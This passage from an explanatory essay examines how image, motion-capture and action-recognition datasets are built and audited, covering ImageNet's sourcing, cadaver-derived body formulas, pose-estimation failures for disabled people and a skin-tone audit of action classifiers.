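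A genealogy can show that people held an assumption, but it can't easily show how much the assumption affected the dataset. A team with the opposite philosophy, using the same search engines, might have collected much the same pictures. ImageNet is also an unusual case because its fame has led to far more talks, interviews and retrospectives than most datasets have.

Hindsight is another danger, since a historian who looks for a guiding idea may find one in what was really an accident. Smits and Wevers make roughly this complaint about the "archaeology of datasets" in *Excavating AI*, arguing that Crawford and Paglen give too much weight to political intention and too little to chaos. The haphazard history of the 1,000-category list supports them. But their objection concerns only why a dataset looks as it does, and a category included by accident can do as much harm as one chosen on purpose.

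### Comparing the same step across datasets

Smits and Wevers's own method is to put several datasets side by side. They followed the five steps described earlier, from choosing a task to evaluation, through the papers on six benchmarks:

| Dataset | Categories | Images | Source of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 101 | 9,247 | Google image search |
| Caltech 256 | 256 | 30,607 | Google image search and PicSearch |
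| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 11,000 | Flickr |
| ImageNet | 21,841 | 14.2 million | Several search engines, with most pictures originally from Flickr |
| MS COCO | 91 | 328,000 | Flickr |
| Open Images | 19,794 | 9.2 million | Flickr |

Comparing datasets can separate one team's quirk from a habit of the field, such as the reliance on Flickr shown in the last column. In 2010 the PASCAL VOC team explained that they used Flickr because its personal photographs were not taken or selected by computer-vision researchers, which they thought made the dataset very "unbiased". MS COCO and Open Images followed their example. Smits and Wevers argue that Flickr's popularity was limited to a particular period. Its users were uploading 4.3 million pictures a day in 2010, but ten years later most of that traffic had moved to apps such as Instagram and Snapchat. Datasets that still draw from Flickr therefore over-represent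 the people who used it at its most popular, and the things they owned. Smits and Wevers say that this bias has received almost no attention compared with racial and gender bias.

The argument is plausible, but they infer the effect from Flickr's rise and decline and from dated categories such as "iPod" rather than measuring it. Caltech 256 also has an iPod category, with pictures from Google and PicSearch, so at least some of the datedness comes from the web of the time rather than Flickr in particular. A direct test would plot the dates of the pictures and check whether models make more mistakes on recent pictures.

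Examining the last step, evaluation, revealed a weakness in a well-known claim. In 2015 the winning program in the ImageNet competition had an error rate of 3.57%, against a human rate of 5.1%, and newspapers reported that computers were now better than people at recognising images. The human figure came from a test with only two people, who had to sort 1,500 photographs into the competition's 1,000 categories, including dog breeds. Smits and Wevers compare this to a contest in reading distant letters between 25 people and 25 pairs of binoculars. The averages also hid large differences between categories. The best program of 2014 was right 94.6% of the time overall, but it correctly identified every red fox and only 59% of the water bottles.

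Smits and Wevers compared only six datasets, which they chose for their influence. Practices common to these six may be absent from specialised datasets, such as those for medical scans or fisheries. Like the coding study, the comparison relies on published papers, so it misses whatever the dataset makers left out of them.

### Watching the clips

Researchers can do all of this without looking at more than a few pictures, and hardly anyone has looked at the whole of a large dataset. The artist Everest Pipkin is an exception. Kronman and Zingerle report in *Suspicious Behavior* (2022) that Pipkin spent several months watching every clip in Moments in Time, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of one million three-second videos, about 833 hours in total.

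Moments in Time was built in 2018 to help automated systems recognise actions. Its clips were scraped from sites such as YouTube and Tumblr, and each is labelled with one of 339 verbs. Clips with the same label can differ widely, which a table of label counts would hide. The Photographers' Gallery in London, which showed the work Pipkin made from the clips, gives examples. "Drumming" includes a school marching band, a performer in a subway station and Animal from *The Muppets*. "Flying" includes a skydiver, who is actually falling, as well as a bee circling a flower, a satellite, a flock of flamingos and the view from an aeroplane window.

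For *Lacework* (2020), Pipkin ran the clips through neural networks that slow them down and invent the missing detail. Machine Vision UiB, a project at the University of Bergen, notes that the distortion makes the clips dreamlike and the people in them anonymous. That is a considerate way to exhibit videos taken without consent, especially compared with how the JAFFE faces were displayed in Milan. But *Lacework* is poor evidence about the original clips, since part of what a visitor sees was never in them.

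Looking at the images in a dataset can expose errors that are not visible in statistics. ImageNet defines "Parisian" as a native or resident of Paris, but many of the category's pictures show Paris Hilton. It defines "reformer" as an apparatus for processing hydrocarbons, but the category is full of Pilates machines and people exercising on them. Counting the pictures in each category would not reveal either error. Browsing tools make it easier to inspect the images. Luccioni examined ImageNet with see:set, a tool Knowing Machines built for exploring training data.

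Some researchers think that critics of computer vision have themselves become too attached to scale. When Trevor Paglen covered a wall of the Barbican gallery in London with an unbroken mosaic of 30,000 ImageNet pictures, visitors could take in the size of the collection but could hardly focus on any one picture. The organisers of a project that started in 2020 instead printed pictures from eleven training datasets as postcards, sent three each to 111 people and asked them to live with the cards for at least a week. A Mechanical Turk worker who received a beach at sunset remembered a labelling task in which "Acapulco" kept appearing among the possible answers, apparently because of a bug. The media scholar Nick Couldry looked at his cards and felt nothing. The organisers took both replies seriously because, in their view, a picture can mean more or less to a particular person than its label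 records.

The postcards are more useful for teaching than for measurement. The organisers chose recipients for their connection with images or algorithms, and published an analysis of 28 replies. Researchers can use such replies to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

Close viewing is usually criticized because viewers pick their examples by hand, and someone who looks for absurd pictures will find them. This objection does not apply to Pipkin, who watched the whole dataset, but it does apply to any handful of clips that someone later describes. Viewers of larger collections have to select, since looking at each of the two billion pictures in LAION for one second would take 63 years of continuous viewing. The best answer is to draw the pictures at random and report how many were drawn. A viewer who sees no wheelchair users in 300 random clips can reasonably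 conclude that they appear in fewer than about 1% of the clips in the collection. (For zero sightings in *n* clips, the upper limit at the 95% confidence level is roughly 3 divided by *n*.) This conclusion would not be justified if the 300 clips had been chosen for their interest.

### Re-enacting the labelling

Artists have also tried to reproduce the conditions in which people label images. In 2007, before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Caltech flashed photographs on a screen for a fraction of a second and asked people what they had seen. Nicolas Malevé, whom The Photographers' Gallery appointed as a doctoral researcher in 2015, staged versions of this experiment in the gallery and elsewhere in a series called *Variations on a Glance*. His thesis, *Algorithms of Vision*, describes how he kept changing the protocol to explore very brief viewing and different groups of participants.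 He wanted to know how a group agrees on an interpretation and how the laboratory's own categories interfere.

An agreement score doesn't distinguish between people who agree because a picture's content is obvious and people who agree because none of them had time to notice anything unusual. Malevé's re-enactments draw attention to this problem, but the viewing conditions differed from those on Mechanical Turk. At Caltech the experimenters controlled the viewing time, whereas ImageNet's workers saw whole grids of small pictures and set their own pace, under pressure to earn. Malevé's work can show what people miss in a glance, but not how long any ImageNet worker looked.

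Kronman and Zingerle address annotators' pay directly. *Suspicious Behavior* is also the name of their online artwork, a mock training course for annotators. The trainee has ten seconds to decide whether a surveillance clip contains anything suspicious. In a later exercise, the trainee labels as many clips as possible in a minute, must get 80% of them right, and then sees what the labelling would pay at one cent a clip, Mechanical Turk's minimum fee. At that rate, a worker needs to label 725 clips an hour, or about one every five seconds, to earn the US federal minimum wage. The makers of VIRAT, one of the surveillance datasets the artwork uses, cut their footage into ten-second segments for annotation. An annotator who watched each segment to the end for one cent would earn at most $3.60 an hour.

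These calculations assume the minimum fee, not what VIRAT's makers actually paid. Still, they give a reason to expect hurried labels wherever requesters pay very little per item. Researchers could check for this by comparing the length of a clip with the time its annotators spent on it.

### Counting what the pictures show

Researchers count images to find out how common something is in a dataset. Smits and Wevers cite audits that counted pictures by country and by the skin colour, gender and age of the people in them. Counting can reveal patterns that a casual viewer would probably miss, such as the shortage of images of angry women in FER+.

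Such counts depend on labelling people by appearance, and developers disagree about whether to do this. In February 2020 Google announced that its image-labelling service would stop tagging people as male or female, because a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance. At the time, ImageNet's makers were arguing for more labels for gender, age and skin colour so that they could correct imbalances. Both positions are defensible, since an auditor has more need to guess people's gender than a commercial service that tags strangers' photographs.

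Even someone untroubled by the principle should worry about the arithmetic. Suppose that an automatic classifier recognises 95% of a group's members and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to the group. The share it reports will be:

measured share = true share × 95% + (1 − true share) × 5%

For a group that makes up half the dataset, the errors cancel out and the classifier reports 50%. For a group that makes up 1%, it reports 5.9%, nearly six times the true share, and about five in six of the people it picks out don't belong to the group. An auditor could conclude that a group is well represented when it is almost absent, and audits of this kind are usually meant to protect small groups.

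Auditors can correct for known error rates, but those rates may vary between groups. Asking the people shown to describe themselves is safer, and this was done for Casual Conversations and later for Sony AI's benchmark FHIBE, but it is impossible for millions of scraped photographs. Some useful counts avoid the problem because a researcher can record the country where a photograph was taken, or whether it shows a wheelchair, without judging anyone's identity. However, counting labels cannot show whether they are correct. An auditor who trusted ImageNet's "Parisian" label, for example, would count many photographs of Paris Hilton as photographs of Paris residents.

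### Testing the trained model

The remaining method is to test a trained model, usually by measuring its performance separately for different groups, places or kinds of movement (disaggregated evaluation). If the model generates video, auditors can request clips and examine them. Gender Shades used its own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, for which a surgical dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels. Scheuerman and colleagues single out the paper as a dataset paper that explains its choices and admits a limitation, its use of only two genders.

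The main advantage of testing is that it works on systems whose training data is secret. The other methods can do little with a dataset like JFT, which is internal to Google. According to Smits and Wevers, JFT has 300 million images and 18,291 categories, and an algorithm applied the labels using signals from the web and feedback from users. Some 2,000 of the categories have fewer than 20 pictures each. Google's researchers published these details, so reading the papers is still of some use, and former employees could presumably be interviewed. But nobody outside the company can view, count or sample the pictures. The secrecy also affects public data. A classifier trained on JFT proposed the labels for Open Images, so outsiders may be unable to trace an odd label there back to its source.

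A test measures what a system does but doesn't show why. If a model does badly on pictures from one country, its training data may have lacked such pictures, the test photographs may have been darker or blurrier, or the company may have set a threshold badly after training. To separate these explanations, researchers need to keep the model and the test the same, change only the training data, and see whether the errors change. Researchers with enough computing power can do this with ImageNet, but only Google can do it with JFT.

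## Whose bodies stand for the human body

Outsiders cannot inspect JFT, but they can trace many of the measurements behind motion capture to published reports. Clinics use motion capture to study how patients walk, film studios use it to animate characters, and makers of home fitness mirrors use it to correct users' exercises. Mona Sloane, Abigail Jacobs and Emanuel Moss, who work in sociology, information science and anthropology, argue that these systems are still based on a narrow idea of the human body from a handful of early studies.

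### How a movement becomes numbers

In a motion-capture laboratory, a technician sticks reflective markers to set points on a person's body. Infrared cameras around the room film the markers, and software combines the camera views to locate each marker in three dimensions. It then fits a digital skeleton to the markers, so each frame becomes a list of joint positions and angles.

The markers sit on skin, so the software has to infer where the bones are. A technician can find an elbow by touch, but the hip joint lies too deep. Skin and fat also slide over bone as a person moves, which causes an error called soft tissue artefact. This error tends to be larger in people with more or looser soft tissue. *The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2024) examines the studies from the 1990s that established how to measure it. Those studies had 37 subjects in total. They gave the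 sex of 33, of whom 26 were men, and noted only two of the 37 as overweight.

Markerless systems do not need a laboratory. They use a neural network to locate the joints in ordinary video, a task called pose estimation. The network is trained on images in which the joint positions are already known. Those positions often come from marker-based recordings, so a markerless system can still depend on measurements made with markers.

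Calculating the load on a worker's knee requires the mass of body segments such as the calf as well as their positions, because force is mass times acceleration. Cameras can measure a calf's acceleration but not its mass, and nobody can weigh a living person's calf separately. The software therefore estimates each body segment's mass, centre of gravity and resistance to rotation, using formulas that start from measurements such as height and weight. Engineers call these estimates body segment parameters.

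### From fourteen cadavers to synthetic people

The formulas go back to research for the US Air Force. In the 1950s W. T. Dempster dismembered the bodies of eight older white men and measured the parts to find out how much room a pilot needs to move in a cockpit. In 1975 Chandler and colleagues did the same with six male cadavers to design better protection against impacts. They chose bodies "in good overall condition", which ruled out obesity, wasting and major surgery.

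Harvey and colleagues describe how Dempster's figures became the accepted truth. Later researchers proposed simpler formulas that assumed each body segment is rigid and uniformly dense, and tested them by comparing the results with Dempster's. Formulas derived from the eight cadavers are still in use, including in software from Vicon, whose systems many laboratories treat as the standard. But other researchers have found that body segment parameters vary significantly with age and gender. Freezing the cadavers had also probably altered their density, so the formulas may not exactly fit even living older white men.

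Sloane, Jacobs and Moss (2025), in *Making Bodies*, follow the inheritance into computer vision. They discuss four further collections:

| Collection | Whom it measured | What later researchers took from it |
|---|---|---|
| CAESAR, 2002 | 4,396 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy | Body shapes |
| Carnegie Mellon (CMU) database | 144 "subjects", an unknown number of people | Movements |
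| Human3.6M, 2014 | 11 actors | Joint positions, for training and as a benchmark |
| SURREAL, 2017 | Nobody new | Synthetic images with labels |

Human3.6M's 3.6 million frames show only six men and five women. The actors performed 17 scripted scenarios, such as eating and pretending to walk a dog. Its makers assumed that the actors' range of body mass index (a measure of weight relative to height) provided "a moderate amount of body shape variability" and different ranges of mobility. Vicon's proprietary software fitted the skeletons, so anyone who trains or tests a model on Human3.6M accepts that software's estimates of where the joints are.

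The 144 "subjects" in the CMU database are skeletons that technicians set up in the software. The same person often came back for another session and was counted as another subject. The database gives no demographic information, so nobody can calculate a coverage ratio for any group.

To describe the population of NATO countries, CAESAR's planners chose the United States for its size and diversity, the Netherlands because its people were the tallest in the alliance, and Italy because its people were among the shortest. This selection is sensible for finding the range of heights that a seat has to fit, but it samples the shapes of human bodies poorly. *Pose-independent 3D Anthropometry from Sparse Data* (2025) notes that CAESAR recorded people in one standing and two sitting poses, but still uses the scans for training and testing.

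SURREAL's makers used a computer to generate images from CAESAR body shapes and CMU movements, which let them produce a great many images without measuring more people. Sloane and colleagues praise them for looking beyond the usual scores and reporting that performance varied with culturally specific and gendered clothing.

The link from the cadavers to these datasets is the weakest part of this history. Sloane and colleagues say that Vicon built its skeleton fitting on the assumptions of the early studies, but they cite no document that shows how. The best-documented use of Dempster's figures is in calculating forces, and a program can locate a knee without data on the weight of the shin. SURREAL's shapes come from scans of living people. The cadavers are therefore a serious concern for systems that estimate the load on a joint, but the eleven actors and the adult body scans matter more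 for systems that only locate joints in a picture.

### What researchers test and what they leave out

Harvey and colleagues reviewed how researchers check motion-capture systems. Between March and August 2023 they searched eight databases, including PubMed and IEEE, for papers on motion capture or body measurement with words such as "accuracy", "error" or "validity" in the title. They used a citation-mapping tool to find earlier work the keywords had missed, and added some frequently cited reports by hand. One researcher screened the titles, then the abstracts, then the full texts, which left 278 papers. One team member read each paper and recorded what kind of error it measured, by what method and on whom.

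Going by the percentages they report, about 235 of the papers validated a system in the period since 2000. The papers used these checks, often more than one at a time:

| Check | Question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent validity | Does the system agree with an accepted one? | 228 (97%) |
| Reliability | Does it give the same answer twice? | 73 (31%) |
| Construct validity | Does it do the job it is for, such as telling healthy from impaired walking? | 34 (15%) |
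| Subgroup validity | Does it work equally well for different kinds of people? | 29 (12%) |
| Robustness | Does it still work when a camera moves or something blocks the view? | 21 (9%) |
| User study | How do people respond to using it? | 7 (3%) |

In 90% of the papers, the accepted system was marker-based, and half of these systems were Vicon's. Researchers in 62% of the papers called the accepted system a "gold standard". A system can get this label because its measurements agree with those of a system that already has it. In 2005, researchers compared GAITRite, a walkway with pressure sensors, with a Vicon system and found a strong but imperfect match. Twelve years later, another team called GAITRite a gold standard when they used it to validate a set of shoe insoles.

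Of the 29 papers that compared groups, 18 compared healthy people with people who had a particular condition, such as Parkinson's disease. Four compared people by sex, three by age and two by body type or weight. Only one paper in the review reported its participants' race. A team designing a device for stroke rehabilitation in Ethiopia validated it in San Francisco. The team reported that 30 of the 31 participants were right-handed but did not report their race. Researchers who build fall detectors often train and test them on healthy actors imitating an unsteady walk.

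These counts show what researchers tested, but not that the systems work badly for the people left out. The review covers only work in English, misses companies' unpublished tests and reports no check on whether two readers would have classified the papers alike. However, the search selected papers whose titles indicated an interest in error or validity, so motion-capture papers in general are unlikely to be more thorough.

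### How two systems can agree and both be wrong

Comparing a new system with a gold standard has a flaw that a little algebra makes plain. Suppose that each system's reading is the true value, plus an error that both systems share, plus an error of its own:

new reading − reference reading
= (truth + shared error + new system's own error) − (truth + shared error + reference's own error)
= new system's own error − reference's own error

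The shared error cancels out, however large it is. Some researchers arrange this by fixing the reference system's markers directly to the new system's sensors, so that sliding skin affects both equally. This is a fair way to compare two devices, but it shows little about how well either one follows the bone.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A man who weighs 80 kg has a prosthesis below one knee, and his clinic wants to know how much force it takes to swing that lower leg forward. The usual formula puts the lower leg and foot at 6% of body weight, or 4.8 kg. The prosthesis and the remaining part of his lower leg actually weigh 3 kg together. The leg accelerates at 10 metres per second squared, so the true force is 30 newtons. The clinic tests two new camera systems against its marker-based reference. System A uses the same formula as the reference, and system B uses the actual weight.

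| System | Mass used | Acceleration measured | Force | Difference from reference | Difference from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.8 kg | 10.0 | 48.0 N | – | 60% too high |
| A | 4.8 kg | 9.8 | 47.0 N | 2% | 57% too high |
| B | 3.0 kg | 10.2 | 30.6 N | 36% | 2% too high |

The clinic would approve system A and reject system B, the only accurate one. Testing more amputees against the same reference would not reveal the mistake, because system A would match the reference as closely for them as for everyone else. Reporting results by group helps only if the reference is right for each group. In this case, the clinic could find the problem by weighing the prosthesis.

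### From a narrow sample to harm

*The Measured Body*, a 2025 essay by Sloane, Jacobs and Moss in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the plainest case that narrow samples lead to harm. They argue that a system built from a few similar bodies treats those bodies as normal and measures other people less accurately, and that employers, doctors and the police then act on the measurements. Software that monitors warehouse workers might warn them too often or too seldom about how they lift, which could affect their jobs. A faulty measurement in rehabilitation could lead to another injury. A system might also fail to register a wheelchair or allow for a pregnant body. They propose touring the country with a truck that records volunteers, a remedy that assumes better samples would help.

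These harms are possible, but the essay documents no case of one. In *AI and the human body* (Hindi, 2024), Jacobs compares motion capture with crash-test dummies, whose male proportions led to higher injury rates for women and children. The comparison shows how a standard body can hurt people who differ from it, but critics of motion capture have no count of injuries.

The claim that other people get less accurate measurements needs evidence as well, since a small sample does not guarantee it. A tape measure that has been tried on eleven people will work on a twelfth. Defenders of the technology can say something similar about parametric body models, which represent any body as an adjustment of a standard one. The most widely used is SMPL, published in 2015. It starts from a template of the body's surface and alters it with ten numbers for shape and 72 for pose. Leaving pose aside, the shape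 works like this:

body = template + β₁ × (pattern 1) + β₂ × (pattern 2) + … + β₁₀ × (pattern 10)

The patterns are the main ways the scanned bodies differed. One might make the body larger all over, and another might make it wider at the waist. To fit the model to someone new, software adjusts the ten numbers until the surface matches a scan or photograph. The result can be a combination of height and girth that nobody in the original sample had, so a model made from a few thousand people can represent others too.

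But the numbers can only strengthen, weaken and combine patterns that were in the scans. *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization* (2025) points out that SMPL learned from adults alone and fits children and infants poorly. The paper uses a version called SMPL-A, which blends in a child's template:

template = α × child + (1 − α) × adult

An α of 0 gives the adult and an α of 1 gives the child. SMPL-A still uses the adult patterns of variation, so its heavy and thin children differ in the same way that heavy and thin adults do.

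Other researchers have widened the range of bodies by different means. *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (2025) observes that human diversity is hard to capture with body scans because they are costly and slow to collect. Its model, Anny, has controls for six traits, including age, weight and muscle, and covers people from infancy to old age. *SOMA* (2026) connects several body models, including Anny and a shape model of its own built partly from 9,326 scans. It names Anny as the only one of these that can represent anyone under 18. *BEDLAM2.0* (2025), a set of synthetic videos, still draws on CAESAR, where most people have a BMI under 30, but includes a larger share of heavy bodies, up to a BMI of 41.

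SMPL's ten shape parameters cannot represent a missing leg. *AJAHR* (2025) adapts SMPL to amputation by giving the missing parts a special "zero" pose, and *ResiHMR* (2026) changes the skeleton to match the person's limbs. Refitting the model addresses much of the concern about height and weight and some of the concern about age, but for limb difference, someone has to notice that the model's structure is wrong and then change it.

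### Tests with disabled people

Pose estimation has a similar problem with body structure. COCO uses the same 17 keypoints for every person, including two wrists and two ankles. An annotator can mark an ankle as hidden but cannot record that the person lacks it. A model trained on these labels learns to predict two ankles for everyone.

*WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) shows errors that Detectron2, a standard model, made on pictures of wheelchair users. The model placed one person's legs on the upper body and another's shin on a wheel, and it missed a wheelchair dancer completely. Huang and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. They cite a survey of 704 open datasets of human movement that found none in which disabled people played sports, made art or did everyday tasks.

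To test the suspicion, the researchers generated sets of 70,000 synthetic frames of wheelchair users and trained existing models further on them. The models then got better at finding wheelchair users and locating their joints in a separate test set. This is stronger evidence than a list of failures because it shows that changing the training data changed the errors. The synthetic people are simplified, though. Their upper bodies follow existing motion-capture recordings or movement generated from text, their legs stay fixed to the chair apart from a little random motion, and all have four limbs.

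Datasets of people with limb differences are recent. *LDPose* presents itself as the first pose dataset for them, and *ProGait* (2025) contains 412 clips of four people trying out above-knee prostheses. For *InclusiveVidPose*, Du, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected 313 videos of 398 people from YouTube and the archives of the International Paralympic Committee. They chose video because a hidden arm and a missing arm can look the same in a single photograph. An accredited classifier of para-athletes trained the annotators, who could mark the ends of residual limbs with eight extra keypoints.

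Du and colleagues found that ViTPose, a leading model, labelled a prosthesis as a natural ankle and put the wrist of a person with a missing forearm on the torso. They also found that the usual score does not measure whether a model recognises that a limb is missing, so a model could predict a nonexistent foot without lowering its score. The labels and the score are both based on the assumption that every limb is present. Du and colleagues therefore added a measure of whether a model's predictions are anatomically consistent. For example, an arm that ends above the elbow cannot also have a wrist.

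In *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label each joint as biological, prosthetic or absent. When they relabelled LDPose this way, only 0.19% of the elbows were prosthetic. They raised the share to 5.81%, mostly by using an image generator to put people with prostheses into new poses. They discarded about 62% of the generated pictures as unrealistic or faulty, and tested only on real photographs.

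After training on the new data, the best model identified 92.3% of prosthetic joints and 85.9% of absent ones. A small, fast model that might run on a phone identified only 53.8% and 27.7%, although it recognised 89.7% of biological joints. More data evidently helps some models more than others, and the smallest models may remain the least reliable for disabled people.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, measured errors in millimetres. They recorded six people who use running blades, with 16 video cameras and a marker-based system for reference, while they walked, climbed stairs, squatted and got up from the floor. Two prosthetists helped to choose the actions. Three existing models then estimated the position of each natural joint from a single video:

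| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| SAM 3D Body | 78 mm |
| MotionBERT | 115 mm |
| AJAHR | 125 mm |

AJAHR did worst even though it is the only one of the three models designed for amputees, partly because it sometimes classified a hidden limb as amputated. SAM 3D Body did best on natural joints but drew a natural leg in place of the prosthetic blade.

Wen and colleagues also report larger errors for people with two prostheses. With SAM 3D Body, the error averaged about 93 mm for the two participants who had lost both lower legs and about 70 mm for the four who had lost one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of applying the model when blades replace both legs. The model may instead have estimated the two participants' size wrongly. Both were between 10 and 19 years old, while all the others were older, and the two groups' errors were almost equal, at 51.3 and 50.6 mm,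 once the researchers corrected for overall size, position and rotation. Six people are too few to separate the effects of age and amputation, and without participants who have both legs, the study cannot show how much of the error is due to amputation.

Body size has had less attention. In *Diversity matters*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kleene (2025) tested a markerless system on synthetic videos of seven people doing 21 movements. Errors rose with weight and BMI, but the correlations were between 0.10 and 0.15, so these traits accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation. Errors depended far more on the movement, averaging 21 mm for pointing and 70 mm for crawling. They were also larger for skin tones missing from the training data, but when the background stayed the same, only the error in estimated body size differed significantly.

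Kleene found no significant difference between men and women. However, the thesis used a male skeleton as the ground truth for everyone, so the test could not have detected an error that came from the skeleton. The synthetic bodies also had no moving flesh and wore skin-tight clothes, so Kleene thinks the results probably understate the effect of weight. Soft tissue artefact in real recordings suggests the same.

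The tests support the critics most strongly on disability, where models fail in obvious ways. In the wheelchair study, new training data reduced these failures. The evidence on weight is limited and points to a small effect.

### A form for recording assumptions

Sloane and colleagues propose that developers record the assumptions built into their systems on a form with seven headings, which they call the motion capture matrix. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a camera that warns care-home staff when a resident is at risk of falling.

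| Heading | What developers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The problem, the setting and why motion capture suits it | Spot residents whose walk is becoming unsteady |
| Approach | Markers, video or worn sensors | One camera in the corridor, no markers |
| Stage | The step they are working on and the products it depends on | A new warning program on top of a ready-made pose model |
| Capture, measurement and inference | The raw data and the conclusions they draw from it | Ankle positions, then step length, then risk of falling |
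| Data | Who is in it and how somebody collected it | COCO, Human3.6M and 20 healthy actors pretending to stumble |
| Validation | What they treat as the truth | A marker-based system, tested on the same actors |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the rest to work | Residents have two natural legs, use no walking frame and stumble as actors do |

Someone who fills in the first six rows honestly will find the last one fairly easy to fill in. In this example, the developers could see before any resident fell that they had not tested the camera on anyone who lives in a care home. Sloane and colleagues say that buyers can use the matrix too, and a care home's manager would be well placed to object to the last row.

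The matrix is a proposal, and its authors report no trial of it. They acknowledge that it leaves out consultation with the people a system affects, and recommend that developers seek guidance from disability groups. The matrix also depends on information developers may not be able to get. A team that uses Human3.6M can record that Vicon's software fitted the skeletons, but cannot list the assumptions in that procedure because it is proprietary.

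## Which gestures and actions are recorded, and what they are taken to mean

Locating a person's joints does not establish what the person is doing. Action recognition assigns a clip to a named action, and whoever uses that label usually adds a meaning. For example, a fist with the thumb pointing upwards can be labelled "thumbs up". The gesture signals approval in most Western cultures but is a profanity in Greece and several Middle Eastern countries, as Lin, Flanigan and Munir point out in *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026). A dataset can lack a movement, label it poorly, or give it a meaning that holds only in some places, and filming more people solves only the first of these problems.

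### Web video and staged clips

Some action datasets consist of clips from the web, including Moments in Time, whose videos Pipkin later reworked in *Lacework*. The best known of these is Kinetics, which covers hundreds of actions. Developers often use its 400-category version, Kinetics-400, for pretraining, much as they use ImageNet for photographs. Other dataset makers film volunteers performing actions. *Ampe-DB* (Biney and Aboah, 2026) gives the example of NTU RGB+D, which has more than 56,000 clips of 40 people. A later extension has 106 people, 120 actions and more than 114,000 clips.

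Web video is varied, but most actions appear in their usual surroundings, such as golf on grass and cooking in kitchens. Models are trained only to give the right label, so if grass predicts "golf" as well as the swing does, training does little to make the model learn the swing. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses the term "static bias" for reliance on still cues such as objects and scenery, and "background bias" when the cue is the background. Such a model can do well on a test set of web videos but fail to recognise a golf swing in a car park.

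Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, found background bias in ordinary classifiers, in models trained to match images with text, and in video language models, which answer questions about clips. Adding a version of the video with the person isolated from the scene reduced the classifiers' bias by 3.78%. Rewording the instructions to the video language models shifted their predictions towards the person by 9.85%. Both gains are modest, and the findings suggest that newer kinds of model share the problem.

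Staging can break the link between action and scenery. If the same people perform every action in the same room, a model can't use the room to identify the action. But staged datasets have few people and settings, and the movements are made on request. Lin and colleagues' own dataset, DUET, shows 23 people performing in pairs at three places on Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Pittsburgh. When they tested existing models on a place that was missing from the training clips, two video models were right 8% and 10% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among the twelve actions. Two models that received only the positions of the joints scored 31% and 38%. Scenery is probably not the only reason the video models did badly, since in many clips one person blocks the view of the other. Without those clips, the video models' scores rose to 19% and 14%.

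### An audit of skin tone

A model that picks up on scenery might also pick up on people's appearance. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (April 2026), Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert give the example of a model that associates Hawaiian shirts with drinking cocktails. In their audit, they test whether skin colour can have a similar effect.

Filming real people would not settle this, because no two people do a cartwheel in quite the same way, and even one person's cartwheels differ. The researchers therefore generated their clips with BEDLAM, the predecessor of BEDLAM2.0, which applies movements from motion-capture recordings to computer-generated bodies. This allowed them to show exactly the same cartwheel with different skin. They varied five things:

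| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Skin texture | 7 |
| Action | 20, all with a matching label in Kinetics-400 |
| Recorded motion | 10 for each action |
| Viewpoint | 2: about 1 metre away, showing the body from the waist up, and about 6 metres away, showing all of it |
| Background | 3: an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium |

Every combination appears once, which makes 7 × 20 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 8,400 clips.

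The researchers tested five models, all trained on Kinetics-400: MViT, SlowFast, TC-CLIP, X3D and Slow. They first varied the viewpoint and background. Moving the camera closer made cartwheels, jogging and yoga harder to recognise, because arms and legs left the frame, but made drinking and crying easier. Recognition of jogging and cartwheels changed little across the three backgrounds, whereas recognition of golf and celebrating depended heavily on the setting. With the autumn park as the background, the models tended to predict a few labels, including golf, whatever the person was doing.

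For each action, Băltărețu and colleagues then chose the viewpoint and background that gave the best average accuracy. Even with these settings, X3D and Slow did little better than chance, so they dropped both models and kept MViT, SlowFast and TC-CLIP. This was sensible, because labels from a model with near-chance accuracy change arbitrarily. With one setting per action, 200 motions remained, 10 for each of the 20 actions, and each motion appeared in seven skins.

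To measure the effect of skin, the researchers took two skin textures at a time and counted how often the model's label changed:

divergence rate = motions that get different labels in the two skins ÷ all motions

If 30 of the 200 motions got a different label, for example, the divergence rate would be 15%. A model that used only movement would score zero for every pair of skins, but all three models scored above zero. TC-CLIP was the most accurate on the synthetic clips and had the highest divergence rate for every pair. Băltărețu and colleagues take this as a sign that greater accuracy may come with less fairness, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

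In the most striking example, a model labelled a movement "cartwheeling" when the person had lighter skin, but "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art that combines dance and acrobatics, when the person had darker skin and did the same movement in the same place. The training videos may explain this. If most people doing capoeira in Kinetics-400 have dark skin and most people doing cartwheels have light skin, a model could learn to use skin colour to choose between the two similar movements. Somebody could check for this imbalance by counting the people in those two categories. In another example, changing the skin colour changed the label from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball", which fits no such obvious pattern. The researchers picked both examples as illustrations, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

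Băltărețu and colleagues then asked whether some pairs of skins changed the labels significantly more often than others. Seven skins make 21 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, 21 tests produce about one false positive on average even if there are no real differences. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference) by the number of tests. Several pairs were significant before the correction, but nearly all of them lost significance after it.

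Skin may still affect the labels despite this result, because the test compares pairs of skins with one another and can't detect an effect that all pairs share. If every change of skin altered 15% of the labels, no pair would stand out. Băltărețu and colleagues suggest that the models may respond to appearance in general without treating any particular skin colour differently, or that the clips are too unrealistic to bring out a pattern.

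### The missing control

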